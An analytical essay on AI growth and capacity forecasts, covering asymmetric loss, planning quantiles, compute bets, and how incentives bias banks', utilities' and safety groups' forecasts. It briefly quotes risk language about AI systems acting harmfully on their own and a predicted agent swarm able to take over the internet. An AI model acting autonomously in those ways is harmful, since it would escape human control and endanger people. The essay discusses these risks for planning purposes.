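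Korinek replies that task difficulty rises gradually rather than dividing tasks into two groups, and that as models improve they will move on from transcribing audio to diagnosing patients. AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams, which supports him to some extent, but exams have marking schemes and so resemble Acemoglu's easy tasks. METR's finding that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment is better evidence for Acemoglu, at least for now. Wages could help settle the question. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, AI is probably still limited to the easy tasks.

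Others think diffusion will be slow even if AI can do the hard tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions can adapt only so fast, so the economic effects will take decades. Economists at the OECD also point to regulation, licensing and liability as obstacles, and in their models AI adds barely 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Health care and education may hold growth back further. If AI makes other goods cheaper but barely changes these services, a growing share of spending goes to the sectors where productivity rises least, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

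The strongest reply is that large profits give companies a reason to remove the obstacles. Goldman Sachs projects 1.5% a year on the assumption that firms will invest, train workers and reorganise once they see a return. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, by doing some of the compliance and approval work itself. Health care would be a good test because it is strictly regulated. If adoption there levels off while use in technology and finance keeps growing, the obstacles are probably institutional, and better models won't remove them quickly.

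Epoch AI's GATE model predicts much faster growth because it contains a feedback loop. Investment buys compute, compute automates a larger share of tasks, and the additional output pays for more compute. The most serious objection is that a few tasks that AI can't do, or that society won't let it do, could limit growth. Defenders of fast automation answer that those remaining tasks would become extremely valuable, creating a huge incentive to automate them too. Whether that incentive is enough depends on how hard the tasks are to automate and whether institutions would allow it.

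Automated research could strengthen the loop. Earlier technologies such as electricity made economies permanently richer, but growth later returned to its usual rate, partly because research still needed people. If AI could do the research, the number of researchers would depend on compute instead of population. Growth could then keep accelerating, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rose even faster. AI Frontiers points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures in hours instead of months. But US patents per researcher haven't clearly increased, and drug approvals take as long as before.

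AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the evidence favoured the slow side. That evidence doesn't refute the fast side, which expects the large effects to come later, so the trend in these measures will be more informative than their current level.

Even a correct growth forecast wouldn't settle the argument between Gartner and Morgan Stanley. If competition pushed the price of AI down, customers would keep most of the gains. Output could then grow quickly while many data-centre owners failed to earn their 12%.

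## How the cost of being wrong changes the number

Two people can agree on every probability and still plan on different numbers, because they don't lose the same amount when they are wrong. Suppose a lender and a cloud company both think the world is equally likely to need more or less than 150 GW of AI capacity in 2030. The lender loses more if demand is low, while the cloud company may lose more if it has nothing to sell when customers arrive. The lender should therefore plan for less than 150 GW and the company for more, and both are being honest. (A forecaster who shades a number because she gains from being believed is doing something else.)

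A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error based on its size and direction. An analyst can combine it with a probability distribution to calculate the best single figure to plan on.

### From costs to a quantile

The simplest version is the newsvendor problem from operations research. A newspaper seller decides each morning how many copies to buy before she knows demand, and unsold copies are worthless the next day. Francis Edgeworth solved a similar problem in 1888 for a bank deciding how much cash to hold against withdrawals.

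Suppose each unit of shortfall costs u and each unit of excess costs o. F(q) is the probability that demand is no higher than the planned quantity q. One more copy saves u if demand turns out to be higher than q, which has a probability of 1 − F(q). Otherwise nobody buys it and it costs o. The seller should keep adding copies until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

u × [1 − F(q)] = o × F(q), so F(q) = u / (u + o)

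The best quantity is therefore the u/(u + o) quantile of demand. If a paper costs 60 cents and sells for $1, u is 40 cents and o is 60 cents, so the seller should buy the 40% quantile, slightly less than the median.

*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the same rule for a forecaster who must give a single number. When loss is proportional to the size of the error, the rule works for a distribution of any shape, and it gives the median if errors in both directions are equally bad. The paper also shows that the margin between the best forecast and the centre of the distribution should grow with uncertainty. For a bell curve, the margin is proportional to the standard deviation if loss is linear. If loss grows exponentially with errors in one direction, the margin is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples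 it. A margin that is right for average uncertainty can do worse than no margin when uncertainty is low.

### Three planning figures from one belief

Suppose everyone agrees that AI capacity in 2030 follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 150 GW and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. Capacity is then as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Any quantile is 150 × exp(0.5 × z), where z is the same quantile of a standard bell curve, which is −0.84 for 20%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%.

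| User | Cost of shortfall to cost of excess | Quantile | Planning figure | Planning margin | Extra expected cost of using 150 GW instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1 to 4 | 20% | 98 GW | −52 GW | 42% |
| Cloud company afraid of running short | 4 to 1 | 80% | 228 GW | +78 GW | 36% |
| Safety planner | 19 to 1 | 95% | 341 GW | +191 GW | 221% |

The last column shows what each user loses by planning on the median. For the safety planner, the expected cost more than triples.

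The lender's ratio of 1 to 4 is easy to justify. It fits a loan that earns 10% of its value over its life if the borrower repays and loses 40% if the borrower fails. The safety planner might be deciding how much compute a monitoring scheme has to cover. Her ratio is right if the expected harm from an unmonitored gigawatt is 19 times the cost of monitoring capacity for a gigawatt that never appears.

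For the cloud company, Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that a gigawatt costs about $39 billion and earns 31% a year when rented out. After an 8% cost of capital, the company misses about $9 billion a year if it is one gigawatt short. An idle gigawatt costs it about $9.6 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years, with $6.5 billion for depreciation and $3.1 billion for capital. The best figure to plan on is therefore the 48% quantile, or just under 150 GW. A company that plans on 228 GW must believe that shortages cost it far more than the missed rent, for example because customers who leave won't come back.

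If better evidence halved the standard deviation to 0.25, the safety planner's figure would fall from 341 GW to 226 GW, with the same median and costs. If she kept 341 GW, she would be planning for the 99.95% quantile, which only a cost ratio of about 2,000 to 1 would justify.

A planner should also add the safety margin only once, to the final forecast. Suppose a forecast multiplies three independent and equally uncertain inputs, such as spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Taking the 95% quantile of each gives roughly the 99.8% quantile of the product, which implies a cost ratio of about 450 to 1. A team can reach that result unintentionally if each member adds a safety margin to their own input.

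### When one mistake is fatal

The quantile rule assumes that the last gigawatt of error costs as much as the first. This isn't true when a large enough error would bankrupt the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the problem in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February.

Amodei gave AI about an even chance of amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. It could take a year or two, or possibly five, though he doubted the latter. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. Data centres take one or two years to build and reserve, so the company had to decide well in advance how much compute to have at the end of 2027.

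If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion by then, and Anthropic could commit to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The table compares that commitment with one of $300 billion a year, an amount he mentioned later in the conversation, and ignores all other costs.

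| Revenue growth | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Left after a $1 trillion compute bill | Left after a $300 billion compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | 0 | $700 billion |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | −$200 billion | $500 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

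Investors might cover a $50 billion gap at a fast-growing company, but they probably wouldn't cover a $750 billion one. Anthropic therefore planned to support revenue in the hundreds of billions instead of the trillions. Amodei accepted that the company might have to turn customers away if demand kept growing tenfold.

For a company in this position, the acceptable risk of bankruptcy matters more than the ratio of costs. Suppose it can survive as long as revenue covers 80% of its compute bill, and it accepts a 5% risk of bankruptcy. If it forecasts a 5% chance of revenue below $150 billion, it can commit to about $190 billion of compute, whether its median revenue forecast is $300 billion or $800 billion.

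Errors in the other direction are less visible. In Amodei's simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research. Customers pay $150 billion, leaving a $50 billion profit. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes compute away from research, so the company earns more now but risks a weaker model later. If demand is lower, the company loses money but has more compute for research. Spare compute therefore has some value, which reduces the cost of buying too much, as long as the company survives.

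Patel objected that Anthropic was buying as if it expected trillions in value to be ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions before 2030. Anthropic's purchases are compatible with that belief, because we can't infer what someone expects from a planning figure without also knowing the costs of error.

Patel's other argument is harder to answer. He said a company with a country of geniuses could have them do its own AI research without waiting for customers, and a rival that bought more compute would have more geniuses. Amodei replied that research spending has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar beyond about $50 billion a year adds much less. If AIs doing research speed up progress a great deal, buying too little compute would be a bigger mistake than he assumed.

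Amodei's caution was also only about Anthropic. He estimated off the cuff that the whole industry was building 10–15 GW in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 GW in 2029. Even if he meant total capacity rather than annual construction, the industry would reach the AI Futures Project's later estimate for 2030 a year early. A world forecast inferred from Anthropic's orders would be far below the one he gave.

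Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which Amodei said the company hadn't planned for. By the autumn, its run rate was on course to reach roughly $100 billion by the end of the year, as tenfold growth implied. Ordering $1 trillion of compute could still have been a mistake, because revenue would have to grow tenfold again in 2027 to pay for it, and a bet that risks bankruptcy can be a bad one even if it would have paid off.

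### Planning for a date

For dates, the margin goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a safeguard costs l for every year it is late and e for every year it is early. By the same reasoning as for the newspaper seller, the best completion date is the e/(e + l) quantile of the arrival date. If being late is 19 times as costly as being early, this is the 5% quantile.

Suppose the time until a dangerous capability arrives is lognormal, with a median of eight years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. Someone who needs to have safeguards ready before it arrives might plan around the 5% quantile, which is 2.1 years. An investor who needs the same capability to repay a loan is hurt more by a late arrival, and might use the 80% quantile, 15.7 years. Their dates are more than 13 years apart, although both people use the same probability distribution.

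The early date may come before a safeguard can be ready. If the safeguard takes three years to build, the planner in this example is already ten months behind. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

Safety researchers don't always give a probability for the early date. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for detailed public plans in case AI can replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. The post describes this as "plausible", which is enough to justify having a plan. But "plausible" could mean 5% or 40%, and those probabilities would justify very different budgets.

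Even with an early planning date, a slower project can be the better choice. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* points out that many plans should deliver their benefits before AI transforms the world, because those that mature later will probably be disrupted. But suppose one project delivers 100 units of benefit after two years and another delivers 300 after eight, and either is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. With the distribution above, the first project has a 96% chance of finishing in time and an expected benefit of 96. The second has a 50% chance and an expected benefit of 150, so it is better for someone who can accept a 50% chance of no benefit. A safeguard against a dangerous capability is different because the harm it was meant to prevent could happen before it is ready.

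### Margins in safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks depend on what a model can do, so they need margins in capability as well as time. Sarma and colleagues explain that evaluations must come before release because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. They recommend basing security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared is much worse than building evaluation capacity too early.

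A developer can turn this into a testing schedule by measuring the interval in effective compute. Suppose it tests its models every time effective compute grows fourfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the tests are about seven months apart. If it grows thirtyfold, as one estimate that includes post-training suggests, they are about five months apart. A fixed six-month schedule would instead let effective compute grow 3.2-fold between tests in the first case and 5.5-fold in the second.

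The developer also needs time to install a safeguard after a test raises the alarm. If this takes six months, the alarm threshold has to allow for another 3.2-fold or 5.5-fold increase in effective compute, on top of the fourfold one. The test should therefore raise the alarm when a model's effective compute is still about 1/13 or 1/22 of the dangerous level.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon, which lets us translate this growth into capability. If the danger began at a time horizon of 167 hours, the alarm would have to go off at about 54 hours with tenfold growth or 42 hours with thirtyfold growth. These thresholds are only illustrative, because no one has shown that a dangerous capability appears at a particular time horizon.

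A testing schedule based on effective compute is only as reliable as its estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely. A developer that assumes too little progress will test too rarely while believing that it is keeping to its margin. Testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after a set number of months, whichever comes first, gives some protection against this mistake.

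### Should governments plan on short timelines?

The argument for planning on short timelines is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, unprepared governments could face dangerous capabilities without safeguards, failures in high-stakes uses, chaotic regulation and a loss of ground to better-prepared countries. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments that prepared will have paid early for evaluation facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway. Defence planners already prepare for events they consider unlikely, such as another attack on the scale of 9/11, without first agreeing on the probability.

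The argument against early preparation is that acting too soon does more harm than it appears to. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Premature or badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and no one can count the discoveries lost as a result. This harm is spread over many people and years, so it attracts less attention than a single disaster.

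The most difficult objection is that unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. If a planner may claim any cost ratio she likes, the rule doesn't limit her at all. In the capacity example, the planning figure is 341 GW at a ratio of 19 to 1, 480 GW at 99 to 1, 703 GW at 999 to 1, and 963 GW at 9,999 to 1.

These high figures also depend on the part of the distribution forecasters know least about. Raising the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the 80% quantile by 9% and the 95% quantile by 18%. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as weak evidence because forecasters have no track record on the question. A 5% chance of an early arrival is even harder to check than a median.

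The objection is strong against arguments that mention only the size of the disaster. A precaution is worth its cost only if

cost of the precaution < probability of the disaster × reduction in harm from the precaution

Even a very large possible disaster doesn't justify a measure that would hardly reduce the harm. The cost of a measure includes delayed benefits and weaker competition as well as the money spent. In the capacity example, if those side effects made each unit of excess 4.75 times as costly, the ratio would fall from 19 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the planning figure from 341 GW to 228 GW. People who disagree about short-timeline planning may therefore share a forecast but differ on what premature rules cost.

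Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as the expertise to evaluate models. They treat strict near-term safety requirements as a bet on short timelines, and say governments should acknowledge this and review the requirements as evidence comes in. Labour policy can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to build the capacity beforehand.

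This division is sensible because acting too early does much more harm with some measures than with others. A government that hires evaluators five years early has spent some money and gained experience, but a licensing law passed five years early may have shaped the industry in ways that are difficult to undo. Planning around an early quantile of the arrival date is therefore easy to defend when the preparation is cheap and reversible, while a binding restriction needs stronger evidence that the danger is near.

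### When a planning figure becomes "the forecast"

Planning figures are misleading when someone quotes them as expectations. If an investor mistook the safety planner's 341 GW for her forecast, he would count on 191 GW more than she expects, or $8.4 trillion of extra spending at $44 billion per gigawatt. If a safety planner used the lender's 98 GW, there would be an 80% chance that the actual figure exceeded her plan. Averaging the three figures doesn't help either, because all three users agree that there is only about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the result, 222 GW.

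Even a request for a "best guess" is ambiguous. For the same distribution, the most likely value is 117 GW, the median is 150 GW and the mean is 170 GW. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) points out that the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economists, doesn't specify which of these participants should report. Of the 108 participants studied, 90 had on average predicted too little growth in US output.

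Close to 30% of the forecasters appeared irrational under standard tests, which assume that errors in both directions are equally bad. When Elliott and colleagues dropped that assumption, the share fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. The asymmetry needed was modest. In a typical estimate, predicting too much growth was about 1.5 times as bad as predicting too little. Academic forecasters came closer to treating the two errors equally than those in banks and industry, but this comparison included only 33 people. The tests are also weak when forecasters have short records, so some of them may have been using information badly.

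If the publisher of a planning figure has stated the quantile and the spread, a reader can recover the median of a lognormal forecast:

median = planning figure / exp(log standard deviation × z)

For the safety planner, this is 341 / exp(0.5 × 1.64), or 150 GW. If the spread is missing, two quantiles are enough to calculate it. The natural logarithm of 341/228 is 0.40 and the two z values are 0.80 apart, so the log standard deviation is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, which again gives 150 GW.

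With less information, the reader can only narrow the median to a wide range. If she knows the spread but only that the cost ratio is between 4 to 1 and 19 to 1, a planning figure of 341 GW could come from any median between 150 and 224 GW. If she knows the ratio is 19 to 1 but only that the log standard deviation is between 0.3 and 0.7, the median could be anywhere from 108 to 208 GW.

A forecaster's cost ratio can be estimated from a long record of her forecasts and the outcomes. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) works backwards from this record to the costs that would make the forecasts rational, and applies the method to IMF and OECD predictions of government deficits. Suppose costs are linear and the forecaster uses all the relevant information. If outcomes fall below her figure 80% of the time, she is using the 80% quantile, which means she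 treats a forecast that is too low as four times as costly as one that is too high by the same amount.

The method needs many outcomes, though. If 16 out of 20 fell below the forecast, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which means a cost ratio between about 1.3:1 and 16:1. A projection of AI capacity in 2030 will have only one outcome, which nobody will know until then, so the reader has to ask the forecaster for her median.

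## How incentives shape forecasts and how to detect it

A forecaster who gains from being believed may present a skewed figure as her honest expectation, whereas a planner who openly states her margin misleads nobody. Banks earn fees from companies whose growth they forecast, utilities earn a return on power plants that a high forecast justifies, and a safety group may find it easier to raise money if the danger seems close. An analyst can use these motives to infer which way a forecast might be biased and then check whether it is, but the motives alone don't prove the forecast wrong.

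### Four mechanisms

Incentives can shift a published forecast in four ways, and only the first requires anyone to lie.

| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misstatement | The forecaster publishes a number she doesn't believe | Internal documents with a different number |
| Flattering choice | Every figure is accurate, but she picks the measure or scenario that looks best | The preferred measure changes when results get worse |
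| Selection | People who already expect high or fast growth become the forecasters, or get quoted | Equally well-informed outsiders expect something else |
| Reputation | She moves towards the consensus to look competent, or away from it to get noticed | Anonymous forecasts differ from signed ones |

Selection can have a large effect even if everyone is honest. Suppose AI capacity in 2030 will be 150 GW, and ten analysts forecast it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. If a company raising money quotes only the highest of the ten forecasts, investors will typically see about 320 GW.

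*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that concern for reputation can push forecasts towards the consensus or away from it. Suppose the consensus is 150 GW, a forecaster's own research points to 250 GW, and she trusts both equally. Her honest forecast is 200 GW. If she wants clients to think she is well informed, and they take forecasts at face value, she will publish a figure closer to 150 GW, because one far from the consensus is more likely to look foolish later. Once clients allow for this, forecasts become less precise but no longer lean towards the consensus. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, she should go above 200 GW, because fewer rivals share the prize if an unusual forecast turns out to be right. With a very large number of contestants, the model gives 212 GW.

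*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, provides some evidence for the second effect. It covers twenty years of forecasts of US output. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it, and those whose employers gained most from publicity departed furthest. An extremely high or low AI forecast from a small research firm may therefore partly reflect the firm's need for attention.

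### What stock analysts' records show

*Equity Analysts: Still Too Bullish* (McKinsey, 2010) compared 25 years of bank analysts' profit forecasts for S&P 500 companies with the results. Analysts usually expected profits to grow by 10% to 12% a year, but actual growth was about 6%. The comparison doesn't show why they were too optimistic.

Comparing banks that have a company as a client with banks that don't gives better evidence about cause. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack made this comparison in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), for 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. An underwriter is a bank that sells a company's new shares to investors. Shares that the underwriters' own analysts recommended did about 18 percentage points worse over the following year than shares that other banks' analysts recommended. Selection might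 explain part of this gap, because a company may prefer to hire a bank that already thinks highly of it.

Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found a similar bias in 1998 among analysts whose banks were underwriting further share sales by listed companies. These analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but their forecasts of near-term earnings were generally no higher. Companies report those earnings within months, so an error in a near-term forecast quickly embarrasses the analyst. By the same reasoning, a bank's forecast of AI spending in 2030 deserves more suspicion than its forecast for next year.

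In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar compared analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts to separate strategy from sincere optimism. A sincere optimist should be positive in both. Many analysts instead combined very positive recommendations, which small investors follow, with comparatively low earnings forecasts, which a company's managers like because they are easy to beat. This combination was more common where analysts had stronger incentives to distort. It also shows that an investment incentive can produce a forecast that is too low.

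Employers also reward optimism. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000 and found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. For analysts covering their own bank's clients, optimism mattered more and accuracy less. Promoting analysts this way will gradually fill an industry's senior posts with optimists, even if none of them deliberately skews a forecast.

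These effects may be weaker now. In 2003, ten large firms paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over conflicts of interest in their research, and regulators separated analysts from investment bankers. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that underwriters' analysts no longer issued more positive recommendations than other analysts, but were still reluctant to issue negative ones. The 18-point gap from the early 1990s is therefore evidence that underwriting ties can matter, but it is a poor basis for adjusting an AI forecast that a bank makes in 2026. Readers can check whether a bank is underwriting an AI company's offering by looking for the bank's name on the cover of the prospectus.

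### Infrastructure forecasts

Forecasts for data centres and power plants resemble forecasts for railways more than forecasts of quarterly profits, because someone has to approve a large investment before anyone knows whether customers will come. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl collected the largest early samples of such forecasts. Their 2002 paper *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun across all the projects was 28%, with averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

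A 2005 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual demand for 210 rail and road projects. Rail planners overestimated passenger numbers in nine out of ten cases, and actual traffic averaged about half the forecast. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but they showed no clear bias in either direction, and actual traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast. If people were simply optimistic about big projects, road forecasts should have been too high as well. Flyvbjerg attributes the difference to rail projects competing harder for public money and needing high passenger forecasts to win it.

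Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters deliberately misrepresent costs. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as planners learned, but cost overruns had stayed about the same for 70 years. Interviews give this conclusion some support. Planners told the transport researcher Martin Wachs that superiors had made them revise forecasts until a project looked worthwhile. But in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls: Deception or Selection?* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern. If governments build only the projects that look best on paper, they will build more of those whose costs were accidentally underestimated or whose demand was accidentally overestimated. An investor should therefore allow for overruns whether or not the forecasts were honest.

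Unlike city transport planners whose trains run empty, a cloud company's shareholders lose their own money when a data centre sits idle. Flyvbjerg's figures are therefore more relevant to the public and regulated parts of the AI build-out, such as transmission lines, than to spending by Microsoft or Google.

### What companies can safely tell investors

In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue forecast, if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors who sue have to prove that the company knew the statement was false. The act doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from bringing its own case.

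The protection excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so it doesn't cover a private company's presentation to investors. A company planning an IPO therefore has good reason to leave forecasts out of its prospectus. It also has good reason to list every risk it can think of, because courts may still excuse a failed prediction that came with specific warnings. Since both choices are partly the work of lawyers, neither is good evidence that executives have changed their minds.

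Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, so the risk language in it can be compared with its executives' forecasts. The same comparison isn't yet possible for OpenAI, which has postponed its IPO to 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Altman zeigt sich gelassen trotz OpenAI-Konkurrenz durch Semafor-Event*.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length alone means little. Companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The content is more unusual, because Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted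 in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

| Subject | Dario Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A probability of 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic or existential risks", if people misuse AI or give it too much autonomy |
| Autonomous agents | In September, said that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

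Both columns describe the same dangers, but the quoted risk language omits the probabilities and dates that Amodei gives. Nolan describes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei gave that range in 2023, he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which is broader than extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger to sound as normal as possible, while Nolan calls the same disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both descriptions are fair, since Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with its own earlier statements.

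Sceptics suspect that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, because a product that could threaten humanity must be powerful. Fisher and Severini quote a second accusation, from Marc Andreessen, a prominent AI investor. He calls some of the people who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen also has a stake, because he invests in companies that regulation might hold back.

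The accusation is hard to settle in Anthropic's case because the same forecast supports both its business plan and its warnings. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centres on AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't build this. It also tells investors that this process could move faster than its ability to make new models safe. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". An analyst shouldn't count the warning as independent confirmation of the growth forecast, since both depend on the company's belief that its models will improve quickly.

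Anthropic has given up some business over its principles. It refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. This is evidence that the company is sincere about how people should use AI, but it doesn't make its forecast dates more accurate.

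### Requests for electricity

Electricity planners get much of their information about future data centres from developers, who have reasons to ask for more power than they will use. *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (London Economics International, 2025) explains that a developer can build in many places and doesn't know which utility will connect it first, so it applies to several for the same project. Applying costs little, and many of the requests behind current forecasts do not yet have a signed contract.

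Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and applies to four utilities. If each utility adds the full request to its forecast, the national total rises by 2,000 MW. If each instead assumes a 25% chance that the developer will choose its territory and adds 125 MW, the total rises by the correct 500 MW. But a utility can't work out that chance from its own queue, because it can't see the other three applications.

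Utilities have little reason to be sceptical of data centres' requests for power. Under traditional US regulation, a utility that owns its power plants charges customers for its costs and earns an allowed return on its rate base, the value of what it has built. If it builds a $2 billion plant, finances half with shareholders' money and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, shareholders initially receive $100 million a year. If the data centres don't appear, London Economics International expects other customers to bear the cost of the plant. The strength of the incentive varies, because regulators can stop utilities from charging customers for imprudent spending, and some utilities discount requests or demand contracts that protect other customers.

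London Economics International also worked for an interested client, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes new gas plants and pipelines in the American South and benefits if forecasts of electricity demand look too high. One of the firm's arguments, that the forecasts would require 90% of the world's additional chips to go to the United States, can be checked separately against chip supply. A utility with no such client supports the claim about speculative requests.

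AEP Ohio's queue of data centre requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after it tightened its requirements in 2025 and a request began to carry a serious cost, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*. Under rules that Ohio's regulator approved that July, large new data centres must show that they can afford the power they sign up for, and must pay for at least 85% of it for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

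Cutting every utility's queue by the same 57% would be a mistake. Some of the developers who left Ohio may have had real projects and moved them to a state with easier terms, in which case the world total didn't change. Others may have lacked the money at that moment. The 13 GW that stayed may also overstate future power use, because projects with deposits can still fail or use less power than they reserved.

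### Chip makers counting the same customers

Double counting also affects forecasts of chip sales. At an event held by the news company Semafor on 16 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that many suppliers are planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). According to a Chinese financial news report (格隆汇, 2026, *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求*), he explained that for a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone estimating how many silicon wafers the industry needed could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to buy. Now there are several suppliers, he said, and each assumes that OpenAI will take all of its chips.

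If OpenAI expects to need 10 GW of chips and discusses the whole amount with three chip makers, each of them can honestly report 10 GW of likely demand. An investor who adds up their forecasts gets 30 GW. If all three order enough memory for the full 10 GW, memory makers may overestimate demand too.

Suppliers have evidence of strong demand. Fakti.bg reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, that Micron has sold over 75% of its memory for the 2027 financial year under contract, and that Coherent, which makes optical components, has filled nearly all of its 2027 capacity. The contracts are better evidence than the growth forecast, but none of this rules out double counting, because a chip maker can sign a binding contract for memory to make chips that its own customer hasn't committed to buy.

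Altman has incentives too, and they conflict. Chip buyers like OpenAI gain when suppliers build too much, because prices fall, so his warning to suppliers went against that interest. But OpenAI also has to persuade investors before its IPO that its own commitments are under control, and he spoke when Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 29% in a month. He didn't obviously change his account of the market for the occasion. A few weeks earlier, in an interview covered in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, he had described a "very supply constrained environment" for memory, but chips can be scarce today even if manufacturers together plan to make more in later years than customers will buy. Fakti.bg reports that he made this distinction at the event.

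### Safety forecasters

The questions about banks' incentives also apply to safety forecasters. Many of them depend on a small number of donors who are worried about AI, and an early date makes their work seem more urgent. Dramatic scenarios also attract readers. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its authors' median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's. They considered 2027 the single most likely year and disclosed the difference, but far more people know the title than the medians. Using the scenario's date was therefore a flattering choice as defined in the table above, despite the disclosure.

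Selection probably influences forecasts more than money does. People who think AI is dangerous and close are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it, and then they mostly talk to others who made the same choice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the experts thought transformative AI by 2070 was about four times as likely as the superforecasters did. This could be because worried people become experts or because studying the subject gives people good reasons to worry, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. Temperament may also matter. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

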